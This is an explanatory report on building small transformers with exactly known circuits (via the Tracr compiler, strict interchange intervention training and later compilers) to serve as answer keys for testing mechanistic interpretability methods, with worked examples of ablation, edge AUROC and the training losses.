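# Generating new transformers with known circuits to test interpretability methods

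## What is a transformer with a known circuit, and why make new ones?

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind almost all current language models. Training sets its weights automatically, so nobody writes down the algorithm it ends up running. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to recover that algorithm from the network's internals. To build a transformer with a known circuit, researchers first choose the algorithm and the parts of the network that will carry it out, then produce weights to match. They can test an interpretability method on this model by comparing what the method finds with the algorithm and parts they chose.

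These models are small, and each usually does one toy task, such as reversing a list. Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023), in *Tracr*, presented a compiler that turns a short program directly into transformer weights. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *INTERPBENCH*, trained 86 somewhat more realistic models, nearly all of them to follow circuits that Tracr had produced. Such models are useful because researchers can check an interpretability method's answer against the known circuit. Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026), in *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, know of no established way to obtain a unique or provably correct circuit for a real-world transformer.

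### Inside a small transformer

A transformer takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words (single letters in the example below). For each position, it keeps a list of numbers called the residual stream. At the start, these numbers encode only the token and its position. Each layer reads the numbers and adds its output to them, so earlier layers can pass information to later ones.

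Attention heads and multi-layer perceptron (MLP) layers read from the residual stream and write to it. An attention head moves information between positions. If x is the residual stream, with one row per position, the head adds softmax(x · W_QK · xᵀ) · x · W_OV to it. The softmax gives each position weights over itself and earlier positions, and W_OV determines what the head copies from them. An MLP layer transforms the information at each position separately.

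For example, a one-layer model might have two heads, A and B, and an MLP, M. Its task is to output 1 wherever the previous letter was x, and 0 elsewhere. Head A copies the previous letter into the current position, and M turns that letter into a 1 or a 0. Head B also writes something, but nothing downstream uses it for this task. At the third position of the input "a x b", A copies the x and M writes 1.

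The circuit for this task is the route from the input through A and M to the output. More generally, a circuit is the subset of a model's components and connections that carries out a given task. Because every component adds its output to the same stream, any later component can use that output, even several layers on. A drawing of the model therefore needs a connection, or edge, from each component to every component that can use its output. GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model with 12 layers of 12 heads, has about 32,000 edges by one common count.

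### Knocking a component out

A researcher can test whether head A matters by overwriting its output as the model runs and seeing whether the answer changes. This is called an ablation, and its result depends on what replaces the output.

Zero ablation replaces A's output with zeros. In the toy model, M would then receive no letter, which never happens in ordinary use. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) found that zero ablation gave noisy results, perhaps because later components rely on the average output of earlier ones as a constant. Mean ablation replaces A's output with its average over many inputs, which mixes all the letters together. This removes the information that varies from input to input and keeps whatever stays constant.

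Resample ablation, also called an interchange intervention, replaces A's output with the output A produces on a different input. For example, we can run the toy model on "a c b" and record what A writes at the third position, which is c. If we then run the model on "a x b" with the recorded output in place of A's own, M receives c and the answer flips from 1 to 0. Doing the same with B leaves the answer at 1. Resample ablation allows a stricter test than checking whether the answer changed, because if A carries the previous letter, the new answer must be the correct one for c.

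Researchers can also ablate a single edge, which changes only what one chosen component receives from another, whereas replacing a component's whole output affects everything downstream of it (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024, *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*).

### What a discovery method returns, and how to score it

Doing this by hand across thousands of edges is slow. Circuit discovery methods automate it. They take a model and a task and return a proposed circuit, which is a set of components or connections. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) introduced the best-known method, ACDC. ACDC starts at the output and works backwards. At each component, it tests the incoming edges one at a time by replacing the value carried by the edge with its value on a corrupted prompt, which lacks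 the feature the task depends on. If the model's output distribution changes by less than a set threshold, ACDC deletes the edge. The remaining edges are the proposed circuit. On a task where GPT-2 small completes "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year, ACDC kept 68 edges, all of which earlier researchers had found by hand.

A higher threshold gives a smaller circuit, so a single run is a poor way to compare methods. Other methods score every edge instead of deciding whether it is in the circuit. Both kinds of method are usually evaluated by edge AUROC, the chance that a method scores a random edge in the circuit above a random edge outside it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

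The toy model shows the arithmetic. Leave out the idle head B, and six edges remain. Suppose a method scores them like this:

| Edge | In the known circuit? | Score |
|---|---|---|
| input → A | yes | 0.9 |
| M → output | yes | 0.8 |
| input → M | no | 0.7 |
| A → M | yes | 0.6 |
| A → output | no | 0.2 |
| input → output | no | 0.1 |

Pairing each of the three edges in the circuit with each of the three outside it gives nine pairs. The circuit edges at 0.9 and 0.8 score higher than all three outside edges, which accounts for six pairs. The edge from A to M scores higher than two outside edges and lower than the one at 0.7. The circuit edge therefore scores higher in eight of the nine pairs, which gives an edge AUROC of about 0.89. (A tie would count as half a pair.) The name comes from an equivalent calculation, the area under a curve that plots the share of circuit edges caught against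 the share of other edges wrongly included as the cut-off is lowered. That area is also 8/9.

Despite this method's score of 0.89, anyone who took its top three edges as the circuit would get one of them wrong and break the route in the middle. The problem is worse in larger graphs, where circuits are sparse. In the test set that Tan and colleagues used, the median circuit held 5.7% of the edges. One of their methods reached a median edge AUROC of 0.946, but when they allowed it no more edges than the true circuit had, only about half of its picks were right (median precision 0.534). Scores also depend on how the curve is drawn. When Tan and colleagues drew it from circuits at ten fixed sizes, ACDC had a lower median than both of their methods, but when they used all the available cut-offs, ACDC had the highest median. Small differences in edge AUROC are therefore weak evidence that one method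 is better than another.

### Why circuits found by hand make a weak answer key

To compute edge AUROC, somebody has to fill in the middle column of the table. For ordinary language models, researchers have done this by working out the circuit by hand. Conmy and colleagues scored ACDC largely against such circuits, and *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* (2024) also used them as its reference standard.

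Wang and colleagues found the most studied of these, which GPT-2 small uses for indirect object identification (IOI). Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". They traced this behaviour to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. Some heads detect that a name has occurred twice, others steer attention away from that name, and a group called name movers copies the other name to the output.

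Wang and colleagues tested their circuit harder than most, and published the failures. With everything outside it mean-ablated, the circuit kept 87% of the model's preference for the right name over the wrong one. But a cut-down version of the circuit did about as well, so this kind of score cannot identify the correct circuit. They then removed the same heads from the circuit and from the full model. If the circuit contained everything the model uses, both should have got worse by about the same amount. They did for randomly chosen heads, but a deliberate search found sets of heads for which the gap between the two reached 87% of the original preference. This is partly because the model has redundant heads. Knocking out all the name movers reduced performance by only 5%, because other heads took over their job. The study also left the MLP layers alone, although the model cannot do the task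 when all the MLP layers after the first are knocked out.

Gupta and colleagues also tested this circuit by resample-ablating one component at a time on 10,000 IOI prompts and counting how often the model's answer was then wrong. The mean error rate was 2.8% for components in the circuit and 0.9% for those outside, leaving out the first MLP layer. The labels are therefore informative on average, but less reliable for individual components, since some outside the circuit had a larger effect than some inside it. About a quarter of those inside had an error rate of 0.8% or less, which was also the typical figure outside. This may be hardly more than the model's ordinary error rate, as Wang and colleagues had found that the unmodified model prefers the wrong name on about 0.7% of prompts. Ablating the first MLP layer made 99.9% of answers wrong, but the reference circuit does not include that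 layer, so a method that reported it would be penalized.

Heads that are correctly labelled as part of the circuit can still show low effects when ablated one at a time, because other heads may stand in for them. Gupta and colleagues mention this redundancy as a possible explanation. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that different discovery methods and metrics each find a different incomplete part of the IOI circuit, and that no single combination recovers all of it. The methods may be poor, or the hand-found circuit may include heads that hardly matter, and we can't tell which from that circuit alone. Miller and colleagues also found that scores of a circuit's quality change a good deal with the details of the ablation, and that no two of the seven earlier studies they compared had used the same procedure.

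A last weakness, separate from correctness, is that the IOI circuit is famous. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) built an automated researcher on the language model Claude Opus 4.1 and asked it to explain the parts of published circuits. When they then asked Claude about the IOI circuit without any experiments, it listed heads by layer and number, along with their roles. The system did not rely on recall alone, since it did much worse when they heavily scrambled its experimental results. Still, few language-model circuits have been worked out in detail, and Haklay and colleagues warn that such a small set makes both memorisation and overfitting more likely.

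### Replacing the test models

A known circuit removes the doubt about labels, provided that the model really uses the circuit its makers specified. But developers can still overfit a method to a benchmark whose labels are public, such as InterpBench. They can run the method on its 86 models as often as they like and keep whichever changes raise the score. After enough rounds, a high score may reflect tuning to those models more than the quality of the method.

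Analysing a circuit by hand takes a team of researchers a long time, so they can't quickly replace the IOI circuit once methods have been tuned to it. This report therefore examines a proposal to generate new models with known circuits. Compiling or training such models might take little effort. If so, the people who run a benchmark could use rotation, which means retiring its models after limited use, before developers have had time to tune their methods to them, and scoring later submissions on new ones.

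Whether rotation helps depends on what the tuning has overfit to. The generator is the whole process that produces test models, made up of the source of programs, the compiler, the training recipe and the checks. Tuning has overfit to the models if its gains on particular test models disappear on new models from the same generator. Suppose a developer tries 200 thresholds on the same 16 models and picks the one that happens to retain a faint edge in two of them. The average edge AUROC rises from 0.90 to 0.94. On 16 new models from the same generator, whose faint edges are in different places, the average is 0.90 again.

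A method overfits to the generator when its gains hold on new models from the same generator but vanish on models made another way. Suppose the generator always places exactly one circuit head in each layer, and a developer makes the method pick one head per layer. The score rises to 0.94 and stays there however many new models the generator makes, because they all share this pattern. On a model whose circuit has four heads in one layer and none in the next, the method would miss at least three of the four heads and pick a wrong one in the next layer.

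Rotation exposes the threshold trick at the first replacement, but it would never expose the one-head rule. Only a model from outside the generator can do that, and ordinary language models, the outside models that matter most, have no reliable answer key.

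## How does Tracr compile a program into a transformer?

Tracr calculates a transformer's weights from a program's source code, without training. The program must be written in RASP, a small language whose operations match what attention heads and MLP layers can do. Nearly all of InterpBench's circuits began as programs compiled by Tracr, so Tracr's limits also restrict what InterpBench can generate.

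### The RASP language

Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav introduced RASP (the Restricted Access Sequence Processing language) in 2021. Each variable in RASP, called a sequence operation or s-op, holds one value for each position in the input. Two s-ops are built in. On the input "hello", `tokens` holds h, e, l, l, o and `indices` holds 0, 1, 2, 3, 4.

An elementwise operation computes a new value at each position from the values already there. For example, `3 * indices` gives 0, 3, 6, 9, 12. It cannot use values from other positions, and neither can an MLP layer.

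A program moves information between positions with `select` and `aggregate`, which together correspond to an attention head. `select` compares every pair of positions and produces a grid of 1s and 0s, called a selector, that marks which positions each position should draw on. `aggregate` then averages a variable over the marked positions.

The main example that Lindner and colleagues use is a program called `frac_prevs`. At each position it computes the fraction of letters so far that are x:

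```
is_x = (tokens == "x")
prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

On the input "x a c x", the first line gives 1, 0, 0, 1. The second line selects, for each position, that position and all earlier ones. The third line averages `is_x` over them:

| Letter | Values of `is_x` selected | Output |
|---|---|---|
| x | 1 | 1 |
| a | 1, 0 | 1/2 |
| c | 1, 0, 0 | 1/3 |
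| x | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 1/2 |

### Six steps from program to weights

Tracr first traces the program into a graph, with a node for each operation and an arrow wherever one operation uses another's result. In `frac_prevs`, `is_x` depends on `tokens`, `prevs` depends on `indices`, and the output depends on both `is_x` and `prevs`.

In step two, Tracr lists every value that each variable could take. It can do this because the user has to specify a fixed vocabulary and a maximum input length. With a vocabulary of x and y and a maximum length of three, `is_x` can be 0 or 1, and `frac_prevs` can be 0, 1/3, 1/2, 2/3 or 1. The rules for building these lists are simple, so a list sometimes includes a value that never occurs.

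Tracr needs the lists because it stores most variables in categorical form. A categorical variable has one dimension of the residual stream for each possible value, with a 1 in the dimension for the current value and 0 in the others. Numerical form instead stores the number itself in a single dimension. Taking an average requires numerical form, so `is_x` and `frac_prevs` get one dimension each.

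Step three translates each operation into a block of weights, independently of the rest of the program. Elementwise operations become MLP blocks. If the input and output are categorical, the block is a lookup table. If they are numerical, the block sorts the input into narrow ranges and gives the right output for each range.

Tracr compiles a `select` and its `aggregate` into an attention head, with the selector in W_QK and the averaging in W_OV. Softmax never gives a position a weight of exactly zero, so Tracr gives selected positions a score of 1 and all others a score of 0, then multiplies every score by 100 before the softmax. The selected positions then share almost all the weight equally.

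A selector may also select nothing, whereas softmax weights always add up to 1. Tracr therefore requires a marker token at the start of every input. The marker normally has half the score of a selected position, so it receives the attention only when no other position is selected. In the example, when the head computes its output at the letter a, the first x and the a each score 100, the marker scores 50, and the two later letters score 0. The x and the a each get a weight of one half, and the marker gets about 10⁻²².

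Tracr also uses the marker to count how many positions a selector picks. It gives the marker the same score as a selected position, and the head copies a 1 from the marker and a 0 from everywhere else. If the selector picks w positions, the head outputs 1/(1 + w), and the next MLP layer recovers w. With three positions selected, the head outputs 1/4 and the MLP layer computes 4 − 1 = 3. Lindner and colleagues use this in a sorting program called `sort_unique`. For each number in the list 3, 5, 4, 2, the program counts the smaller numbers, which gives 1, 3, 2, 0. These counts are the numbers' places in the sorted list, and a second head moves each number to its place.

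In step four, Tracr assigns the blocks to layers. A block must come after the blocks whose results it uses, and attention and MLP layers must alternate, starting with attention. Finding the smallest model that satisfies both constraints is a hard search problem, so Tracr uses heuristics. The resulting order is always correct, but the model is sometimes larger than necessary.

Step five reserves separate dimensions of the residual stream for each variable throughout the network, at right angles to those of every other variable, so no variable can overwrite or interfere with another. The last step merges blocks that run in parallel, splits W_QK and W_OV into the four matrices that a standard attention head uses, and adjusts their shapes to fit the network.

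### The compiled example

Lindner and colleagues compiled `frac_prevs` for inputs of up to five letters drawn from a, b, c and x. The model's residual stream has 14 dimensions:

| Dimensions | Number | Content |
|---|---|---|
| `tokens` | 6 | which token is here: a, b, c, x, the start marker or padding |
| `indices` | 5 | which position this is, from 0 to 4 |
| `one` | 1 | always 1, for use as a constant |
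| `is_x` | 1 | whether the letter is x |
| `frac_prevs` | 1 | the output |

The embedding, which turns the input into numbers, fills the first twelve. At the letter a, for instance, it writes a 1 into the dimensions for "token a", "position 1" and `one`. The model's four layers then do the following:

| Layer | Variable written | x | a | c | x |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention 1 | none | | | | |
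| MLP 1 | `is_x` | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Attention 2 | `frac_prevs` | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| MLP 2 | none | | | | |

The program needs only one MLP layer followed by one attention head. Attention 1 and MLP 2 write nothing, and are included only because the architecture has to start with an attention layer and have an MLP layer after every attention layer.

### Reading off the circuit

The circuit labels come from Tracr's record of where it put each of the program's operations. A component is in the circuit if it holds at least one operation. For `frac_prevs`, the circuit consists of MLP 1 and the head in Attention 2.

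The reserved dimensions determine the circuit's edges. Only one component writes each variable, so a component that reads the variable must get it from that writer. The circuit has four edges: MLP 1 reads the letter from the input, the head reads positions from the input and `is_x` from MLP 1, and the output reads `frac_prevs` from the head. With one head in each attention layer, the model has 15 possible edges, and the other 11 carry nothing that the program uses.

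This label is exact, unlike the IOI circuit found by hand, because nobody has to infer it from ablations. The compiled model has no backup heads unless the program itself contains a backup. The softmax makes the numbers very slightly inexact, but this doesn't change which components perform the computation.

The label also depends on each selector becoming exactly one attention head. Lindner and colleagues left out an automatic rewriting feature partly because it would have broken this match.

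### What Tracr cannot compile

An attention head in a Tracr model can compare only categorical variables. To select positions by a number, the model needs a separate dimension for every value the number could take. Positions are encoded the same way, so doubling the maximum input length doubles the number of `indices` dimensions. Lookup tables grow faster, because a table with two inputs needs an entry for every pair of values. Two variables with 100 values each need 10,000 entries.

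RASP lets a program combine selectors with "and", "or" and "not", but Tracr mostly doesn't support this. For "or", adding the scores of two selectors gives 2 where both select a position and 1 where only one does. Tracr then multiplies the scores by 100, so positions at 200 get practically all the attention and those at 100 get practically none, although "or" should treat them equally. Lindner and colleagues proved that, when the two selectors use separate variables, no other choice of scores solves this except in very restricted cases. "And" works once, but the result can't be combined with another selector.

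A programmer can get around this by merging variables into pairs, but this takes many more dimensions (two variables with ten values each become one with 100). Lindner and colleagues compiled a program for every task in the original RASP paper, after rewriting a few. The hardest task was checking that several types of brackets are balanced.

Other limits are harder to program around. Tracr models have no layer normalisation, the step in ordinary transformers that rescales the residual stream before each layer uses it. A RASP selector either selects a position or doesn't, whereas a trained attention head can attend a little to one word and a lot to another. RASP programs also produce one answer at each position, while a language model produces a probability for every possible next token. Many circuits in language models raise or lower these probabilities, as the name movers in the IOI circuit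 do, and RASP cannot express that.

### Why the weights look unnatural

Gupta and colleagues point out that most weights and activations in a Tracr model are zero, and the model uses only a small part of its capacity for the task. Trained models spread their computation over far more of their weights.

Tracr models also lack superposition, the tendency of trained networks to store more features than they have dimensions by letting features overlap. Tracr gives every variable its own dimensions, even in layers that never use it. For example, printing the residual stream of the compiled `frac_prevs` model shows the fraction in its own dimension. The pattern is regular enough that *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers* (2024) tried to train a network to turn Tracr weights back into RASP code.

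A discovery method could therefore do well on Tracr models just by ignoring everything that is zero, which would not help it on a trained model. Lindner and colleagues accept this point and recommend treating tests on compiled models as a minimum requirement. A method that fails on such a clean model has a serious problem, but passing is weak evidence that it would work on a trained one.

### Squeezing the residual stream

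Lindner and colleagues tried to make their models more realistic by compressing them. They trained a single matrix, W, that maps the original residual stream to one with fewer dimensions. Every layer writes to the smaller stream through W and reads from it through the transpose of W. All other weights stay frozen. They trained W to make the compressed model match both the original model's final output and the output of each of its layers.

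Compressing the stream for `frac_prevs` from 14 dimensions to six caused essentially no loss of performance, but compressing it further made performance worse. At eight dimensions, the variables that matter (`is_x`, `frac_prevs` and the dimension for "token x") mostly kept their own dimensions. W dropped the dimensions for a, b and c, which the task doesn't need, and made the position dimensions overlap. Earlier researchers had seen this kind of superposition in simpler networks, so in this respect the compression worked.

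The results for `sort_unique` were less reassuring. The compressed model sorted almost perfectly, but its layer outputs had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with those of the original, where 1 would mean they point the same way. Lindner and colleagues traced the difference to how each number's target position is stored. The original model stores it in categorical form, while the compressed model seems to store it as a single number. They concluded that the compiler's annotations no longer give the exact ground truth for the compressed model.

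Labels that cover only heads and MLP layers may well still be right here, because the same components probably still compute and use the target place. But a test of how a variable is stored would have a wrong answer key. Good accuracy on the task did not guarantee that a compressed model still worked as the program specified, so each one would need its own check.

Gupta and colleagues had a different reason for rejecting linear compression. It leaves the model's structure unchanged, so a component that was entirely zero before compression stays zero. In `frac_prevs`, Attention 1 and MLP 2 would still write nothing, and a method could easily rule them out. In a trained model, the components outside a circuit are usually active, and a discovery method has to determine that this activity doesn't matter for the task. To get such models, Gupta and colleagues trained new networks and used the Tracr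 models only as a specification.

### Later compilers

*ALTA* (Shaw, Cohan and colleagues, 2024) presented a language and compiler that remove some of Tracr's limits on size and length. ALTA replaces full lookup tables with lists of rules that cover only the cases a program needs. For example, checking whether a five-letter string is one of 1,000 known words requires 26⁵ entries (nearly 12 million) in a full table, but only 1,000 rules in ALTA. Shaw and colleagues used this to compile a program that translates commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions. Its variables have more than 10⁶⁰ possible combinations of values, but the MLP layers need fewer than 2,000 hidden units.

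ALTA also supports loops by repeating one layer, with the same weights, as often as the input requires. Some programs that combine loops with relative positions ("the previous token" instead of "token 7") have no fixed maximum input length. One ALTA program adds two numbers of any length, using N + 2 layers when the longer number has N digits. The compiled model got every sampled sum right for numbers of up to 50 digits. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) later modified the compiler to need fewer weights, for example by storing a yes-or-no variable in one dimension instead of two.

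ALTA shares several of Tracr's other limits. Its models have no layer normalisation, their attention is all-or-nothing, the keys that heads compare have to be categorical, and outputs can't be probability distributions. ALTA also repeats one layer many times, which is unusual for a language model. The command-translating program needs up to 512 repetitions for its longest inputs. Shaw and colleagues suggest that ALTA could supply test cases for interpretability tools, but they did not build any test cases.

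Layer normalisation is a problem for compilers because it multiplies everything in the residual stream by a factor that differs from token to token, so a value stored as 3 might become 0.3 or 30. The compiler in *A CPU Inside an LLM* (Sah, 2026) avoids this problem by storing a reference value next to each variable. Normalisation multiplies both by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same, and the compiled MLP layers recover that ratio. The method also works with MLP layers that have no constant terms and with the relative position encoding common in current models, both of which violate Tracr's assumptions.

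Sah used the compiler to write arithmetic circuits into two existing language models, IBM's Granite 4.2 3B and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 4B, without training. The models then solved 99.2% and 100% of six-digit problems, respectively. This puts an exactly known circuit inside a real language model, which Tracr cannot do. Such a model would still be an easy test for a discovery method, because the compiler adds new dimensions to the residual stream for the circuit and keeps them separate from the model's own. The compiler also covers only a narrow range of programs so far, mainly arithmetic and simple logic.

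*LM2* (Chawla and Dhiman, 2026) describes a whole processor that other engineers compiled into extra layers of Qwen3.5-4B. The processor can run ordinary C programs, which go far beyond what RASP can express. This approach is less useful for generating test models, because the circuit in the weights is the processor, which probably stays much the same whichever program it runs. Chawla and Dhiman compiled a small trained story generator into Qwen3.5-0.8B. They had to design it around the host's number format, which represents every whole number exactly only between −256 and 256. They know exactly which layers hold the generator, but its algorithm came from training, so nobody specified it in advance.

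*Tracr-Injection* (2025) combined compiling with training. It trained an existing language model to reproduce the internal values of a Tracr model, layer by layer. Training may not copy the algorithm perfectly, so this method lacks the guarantee that comes with calculated weights.

### How long compiling takes

Compiling with Tracr is fast because it involves no training. DeepMind, which released the code, says the project's full test suite takes about 60 seconds to run. It gives no figure for a single model, but a small program probably compiles in seconds. By contrast, when Lindner and colleagues used training to compress models, each one took between one and four hours on two processor cores, even though they were adjusting only one matrix.

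## How does strict interchange intervention training give a model a chosen circuit?

Strict interchange intervention training (SIIT) trains a new transformer from random weights, using the Tracr model only for the algorithm and the right answers. Researchers normally use interchange interventions to examine a trained model, but Gupta and colleagues use them during training to push each part of the algorithm into a component they have chosen and keep it out of the others.

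### Two models and a map between them

The Tracr model is the high-level model, and the transformer being trained is the low-level model. The alignment Π maps each component of the high-level circuit to the low-level component that must do the same job. Low-level components that Π leaves out are called spare components here.

In the `frac_prevs` program, which computes the fraction of letters so far that are x, an MLP layer computes `is_x` and an attention head in the next layer averages it. Suppose the new transformer has two layers with four heads each. The alignment keeps every component in its own layer, so `is_x` goes to the first MLP layer. Gupta and colleagues randomly pick one of the four heads in the second layer to do the averaging. Two of the new model's ten components are then aligned, and the other eight are spare.

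The alignment is no finer than whole attention heads. Gupta and colleagues warn users that the training does not fix how a head works internally, for example how much depends on where it attends and how much on what it copies. A discovery method that reports only part of a head should therefore be credited with finding the whole head.

### Training a component to carry the right value

Geiger, Wu and colleagues introduced interchange intervention training (IIT) in 2022, in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*. Each training step uses two inputs, a base b and a source s. Let Swap(M, b, s, V) be the output of model M on the base when component V has the activation it would have on the source. With H for the high-level model and L for the low-level model, the IIT loss is:

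```
IIT loss = sum over pairs (b, s) of
           Loss( Swap(H, b, s, V), Swap(L, b, s, Π(V)) )
```

Training makes the same swap in both models and penalises the new transformer for any difference between their outputs. The loss is cross-entropy if the outputs are categories and squared error if they are numbers.

One InterpBench task shows why this controls what a component carries. At each position, the model must output the fraction of tokens so far that are opening brackets minus the fraction that are closing brackets. Suppose the program uses one head to compute each fraction. At the end of the base input "( ( ) a", the fractions are 1/2 and 1/4, so the answer is 1/4. At the end of the source input ") ) ) (", they are 1/4 and 3/4, so the answer is −1/2. If we run the high-level model on the base but replace the output of the opening-bracket head with its output on the source, the model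 returns 1/4 − 1/4 = 0, which is not the right answer for either input.

The new transformer can output 0 here only if its aligned head carries the fraction of opening brackets. If the head carried the whole answer instead, the swap would give −1/2 and the loss would be high. Running the Tracr model gives the required output for any swap, so nobody has to label these mixed cases by hand.

### What IIT misses

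IIT swaps only aligned components, so a spare component can affect the output without any penalty. Gupta and colleagues illustrate this with a target function of 3x + 2 and a network with three nodes, one of them aligned. Suppose the aligned node carries 3x, the two spare nodes carry +x and −x, and the output is the sum of all three plus 2. The spare nodes cancel, so the network is always right. With a base of 1 and a source of 2, the possible swaps give:

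| Swapped | Aligned node | +x node | −x node | Output | Required |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 3 | 1 | −1 | 5 | 5 |
| aligned node | 6 | 1 | −1 | 8 | 8 |
| +x node | 3 | 2 | −1 | 6 | 5 |
| −x node | 3 | 1 | −2 | 4 | 5 |
| both spare nodes | 3 | 2 | −2 | 5 | 5 |

Swapping the aligned node gives the required 8. This swap gives the required output for every pair of inputs, since 3s + b − b + 2 = 3s + 2, so the IIT loss is exactly zero. However, IIT never swaps the +x node, and doing so gives 6 instead of the required 5.

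This would make the answer key incomplete, because the key lists only the aligned node. A discovery method that tested the three nodes would correctly find that each affects the output, but it would be marked wrong on two of them.

Geiger and colleagues had argued that zero IIT loss makes the high-level model a "constructive abstraction" of the network, meaning that it correctly describes the network under interventions. In a later account of the project, Gupta and colleagues explain that this argument covers only interventions on aligned components, while the original definition also includes unaligned ones. They give an example of a small network with zero IIT loss in which changing one unaligned unit flips the output. Zero IIT loss therefore guarantees that the aligned components work as intended, but a circuit can serve as an answer key for testing interpretability methods only if the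 unaligned components also have no effect.

### The strictness loss and the training loop

SIIT adds a second loss, which swaps a spare component U and requires the output to stay correct for the base input, written y_b:

```
strictness loss = sum over pairs (b, s) of
                  Loss( y_b, Swap(L, b, s, U) )
```

In the example, swapping the +x node gives 6 instead of 5, a squared error of 1. Training can remove this error only by making the output independent of that node's value.

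A spare component can still contribute a constant. Suppose a spare node always wrote 2, and the model needed that 2 to output 3x + 2. Swapping in the node's output from another input would replace one 2 with another, so the strictness loss would be zero, but replacing its output with zero would make the model's answer wrong. The strictness loss also covers only inputs from the task, so a spare component may become active on other inputs.

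Gupta and colleagues considered other ways to keep the spare components out, such as freezing their weights or stopping the training signal from reaching them, but none worked as well. They suggest this may be because the models have very small residual streams and start from random weights. A frozen spare component keeps adding noise to the few dimensions that the circuit needs, whereas the strictness loss greatly shrinks the output of some spare components.

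The third loss, which Geiger and colleagues had already proposed for IIT, is the ordinary one for getting the task right without any swap:

```
behaviour loss = sum over inputs b of Loss( y_b, L(b) )
```

The original training loop repeats these steps:

1. Draw a base and a source from the training data.
2. Pick a component of the high-level circuit at random, and look up the low-level component aligned with it.
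3. Make the swap in both models, compute the IIT loss, and update the low-level model's weights. The Tracr model's weights never change.
4. Pick a spare component at random, swap it in the low-level model, compute the strictness loss, and update the weights again.
5. Run the low-level model on the base without a swap, compute the behaviour loss, and update the weights a third time.

Each update uses a batch of 512 examples. The training loop multiplies each loss by a weight before updating the model. For the first 16 models, Gupta and colleagues set this weight to 1 for the IIT and behaviour losses and to between 0.4 and 10 for the strictness loss, depending on the task.

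Training stops when the model passes two checks on held-out inputs. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) measures how often the high-level and low-level models agree after the same swap of an aligned component. Strict interchange intervention accuracy (SIIA) measures how often the low-level model's output stays the same after a swap of an unaligned component. The first 16 models had to reach 100% on both.

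The strictness weight sets the tradeoff between these two goals. Gupta and colleagues varied it on four tasks and found that 0.5 gave the best results on average after ten epochs (passes through the training data). Lower weights reduced SIIA and higher ones reduced IIA. Results also varied with the random starting point, by several percentage points on some tasks and very little on others.

### Later changes to the recipe

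The training loop updates the weights three times per batch, each time to reduce a different loss, so one update may undo part of another. In *Crafting Polysemantic Transformer Benchmarks with Known Circuits*, Anders and Garriga-Alonso (2024) wanted to add the three losses together and update once for models in which several circuits share an MLP layer. Gupta and colleagues had found that a single update trained worse, and Anders got the same result with standard settings.

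The cause seemed to be Adam, the optimiser that updates the weights. Adam keeps two running averages, one of recent gradients and one of their squares, and uses them to set the direction and size of each step. A setting called β₂ controls how many steps the average of squares covers, which is roughly the last 1,000 at the usual value of 0.999 and the last ten at 0.9. Anders suspected that averaging over so many steps was interfering with training. Training with one summed loss converged once β₂ was lowered to 0.9, with the corresponding setting for gradients left at 0.9. Gupta and colleagues adopted the change for their later models and report that it made training more stable.

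A separate change concerns which spare components the training loop swaps. The original loop swaps one at a time and leaves the others intact. Anders and Garriga-Alonso worried that the model could learn backup behaviour, in which other components compensate for the swapped one. Suppose the aligned head and two spare heads all carry 3x, and the next layer takes their median and adds 2. With a base of 1 and a source of 2, swapping one spare head gives the values 3, 6 and 3. The median is still 3 and the output is still 5, so the strictness loss is zero. Swapping both spare heads gives 3, 6 and 6, which changes the output to 8.

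The IIT loss would detect the fault in this particular model, because swapping the aligned head gives 6, 3 and 3, so the output stays at 5 when it should become 8. But a circuit with two aligned heads can have a fault that none of the original losses detects. Suppose the target is x + y, aligned heads P and Q carry x and y, and spare heads B and C carry copies. If the output is P + Q + (B − P)(C − Q), swapping any single head makes only one bracket non-zero, so the product stays at zero and the output is correct. Swapping B and C together makes both brackets non-zero and the output wrong.

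Anders and Garriga-Alonso therefore swap a random set of spare components at each step, including each one with probability 0.5. With two spare heads, a quarter of the steps swap both, half swap exactly one, and a quarter swap neither. This prevents a component from relying on its backup being intact. Swapping every spare component at each step would be worse. In the table for 3x + 2, swapping both spare nodes gives the correct 5, and the fault appears only when exactly one of them is swapped.

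They described the worry about backup as speculation, and it is unclear how often the original loop produces such behaviour. But the new rule adds almost no computation, since swapping several components takes one run of the model, the same as swapping one.

Strict interchange intervention training also differs from the original method in three smaller ways. The learning rate, which scales every update, falls steadily from 0.001 to 0.0002 instead of staying at 0.001. The behaviour loss has a weight of 0.4 instead of 1, because it encourages the model to use all its components while the strictness loss encourages it to use few. The IIA check averages over every aligned component instead of testing only one per batch.

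### Building InterpBench

Gupta and colleagues compiled RASP programs from two sources. They generated 26 programs by showing GPT-4 a few examples and asking for more, and took 59 from TracrBench, a collection that Thurnherr and Scheurer published in 2024 and also wrote with the help of language models. The first release had 16 models based on Tracr circuits and one for the IOI task, and all the experiments in the paper used these 17. Gupta and colleagues later used the revised recipe to add 69 more models, 10 from their own programs and 59 from TracrBench.

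For each program, they compiled a Tracr model and based the new transformer's size on it. They raised the number of heads per layer to as many as four, where Tracr usually needs one or two, so that some heads would be spare. They halved the size of each head, made the residual stream as wide as a layer's heads combined, and made the MLP layers four times as wide as the residual stream.

The resulting models are tiny. Iván Arcuschin's *Add new models* updated the repository's records along with a batch of ten models. The records list several models with two layers, a four-dimensional residual stream and 384 weights in their attention and MLP matrices. The model that computes the fraction of x in longer inputs has 345,600 such weights, and one of the IOI models has about 2.5 million.

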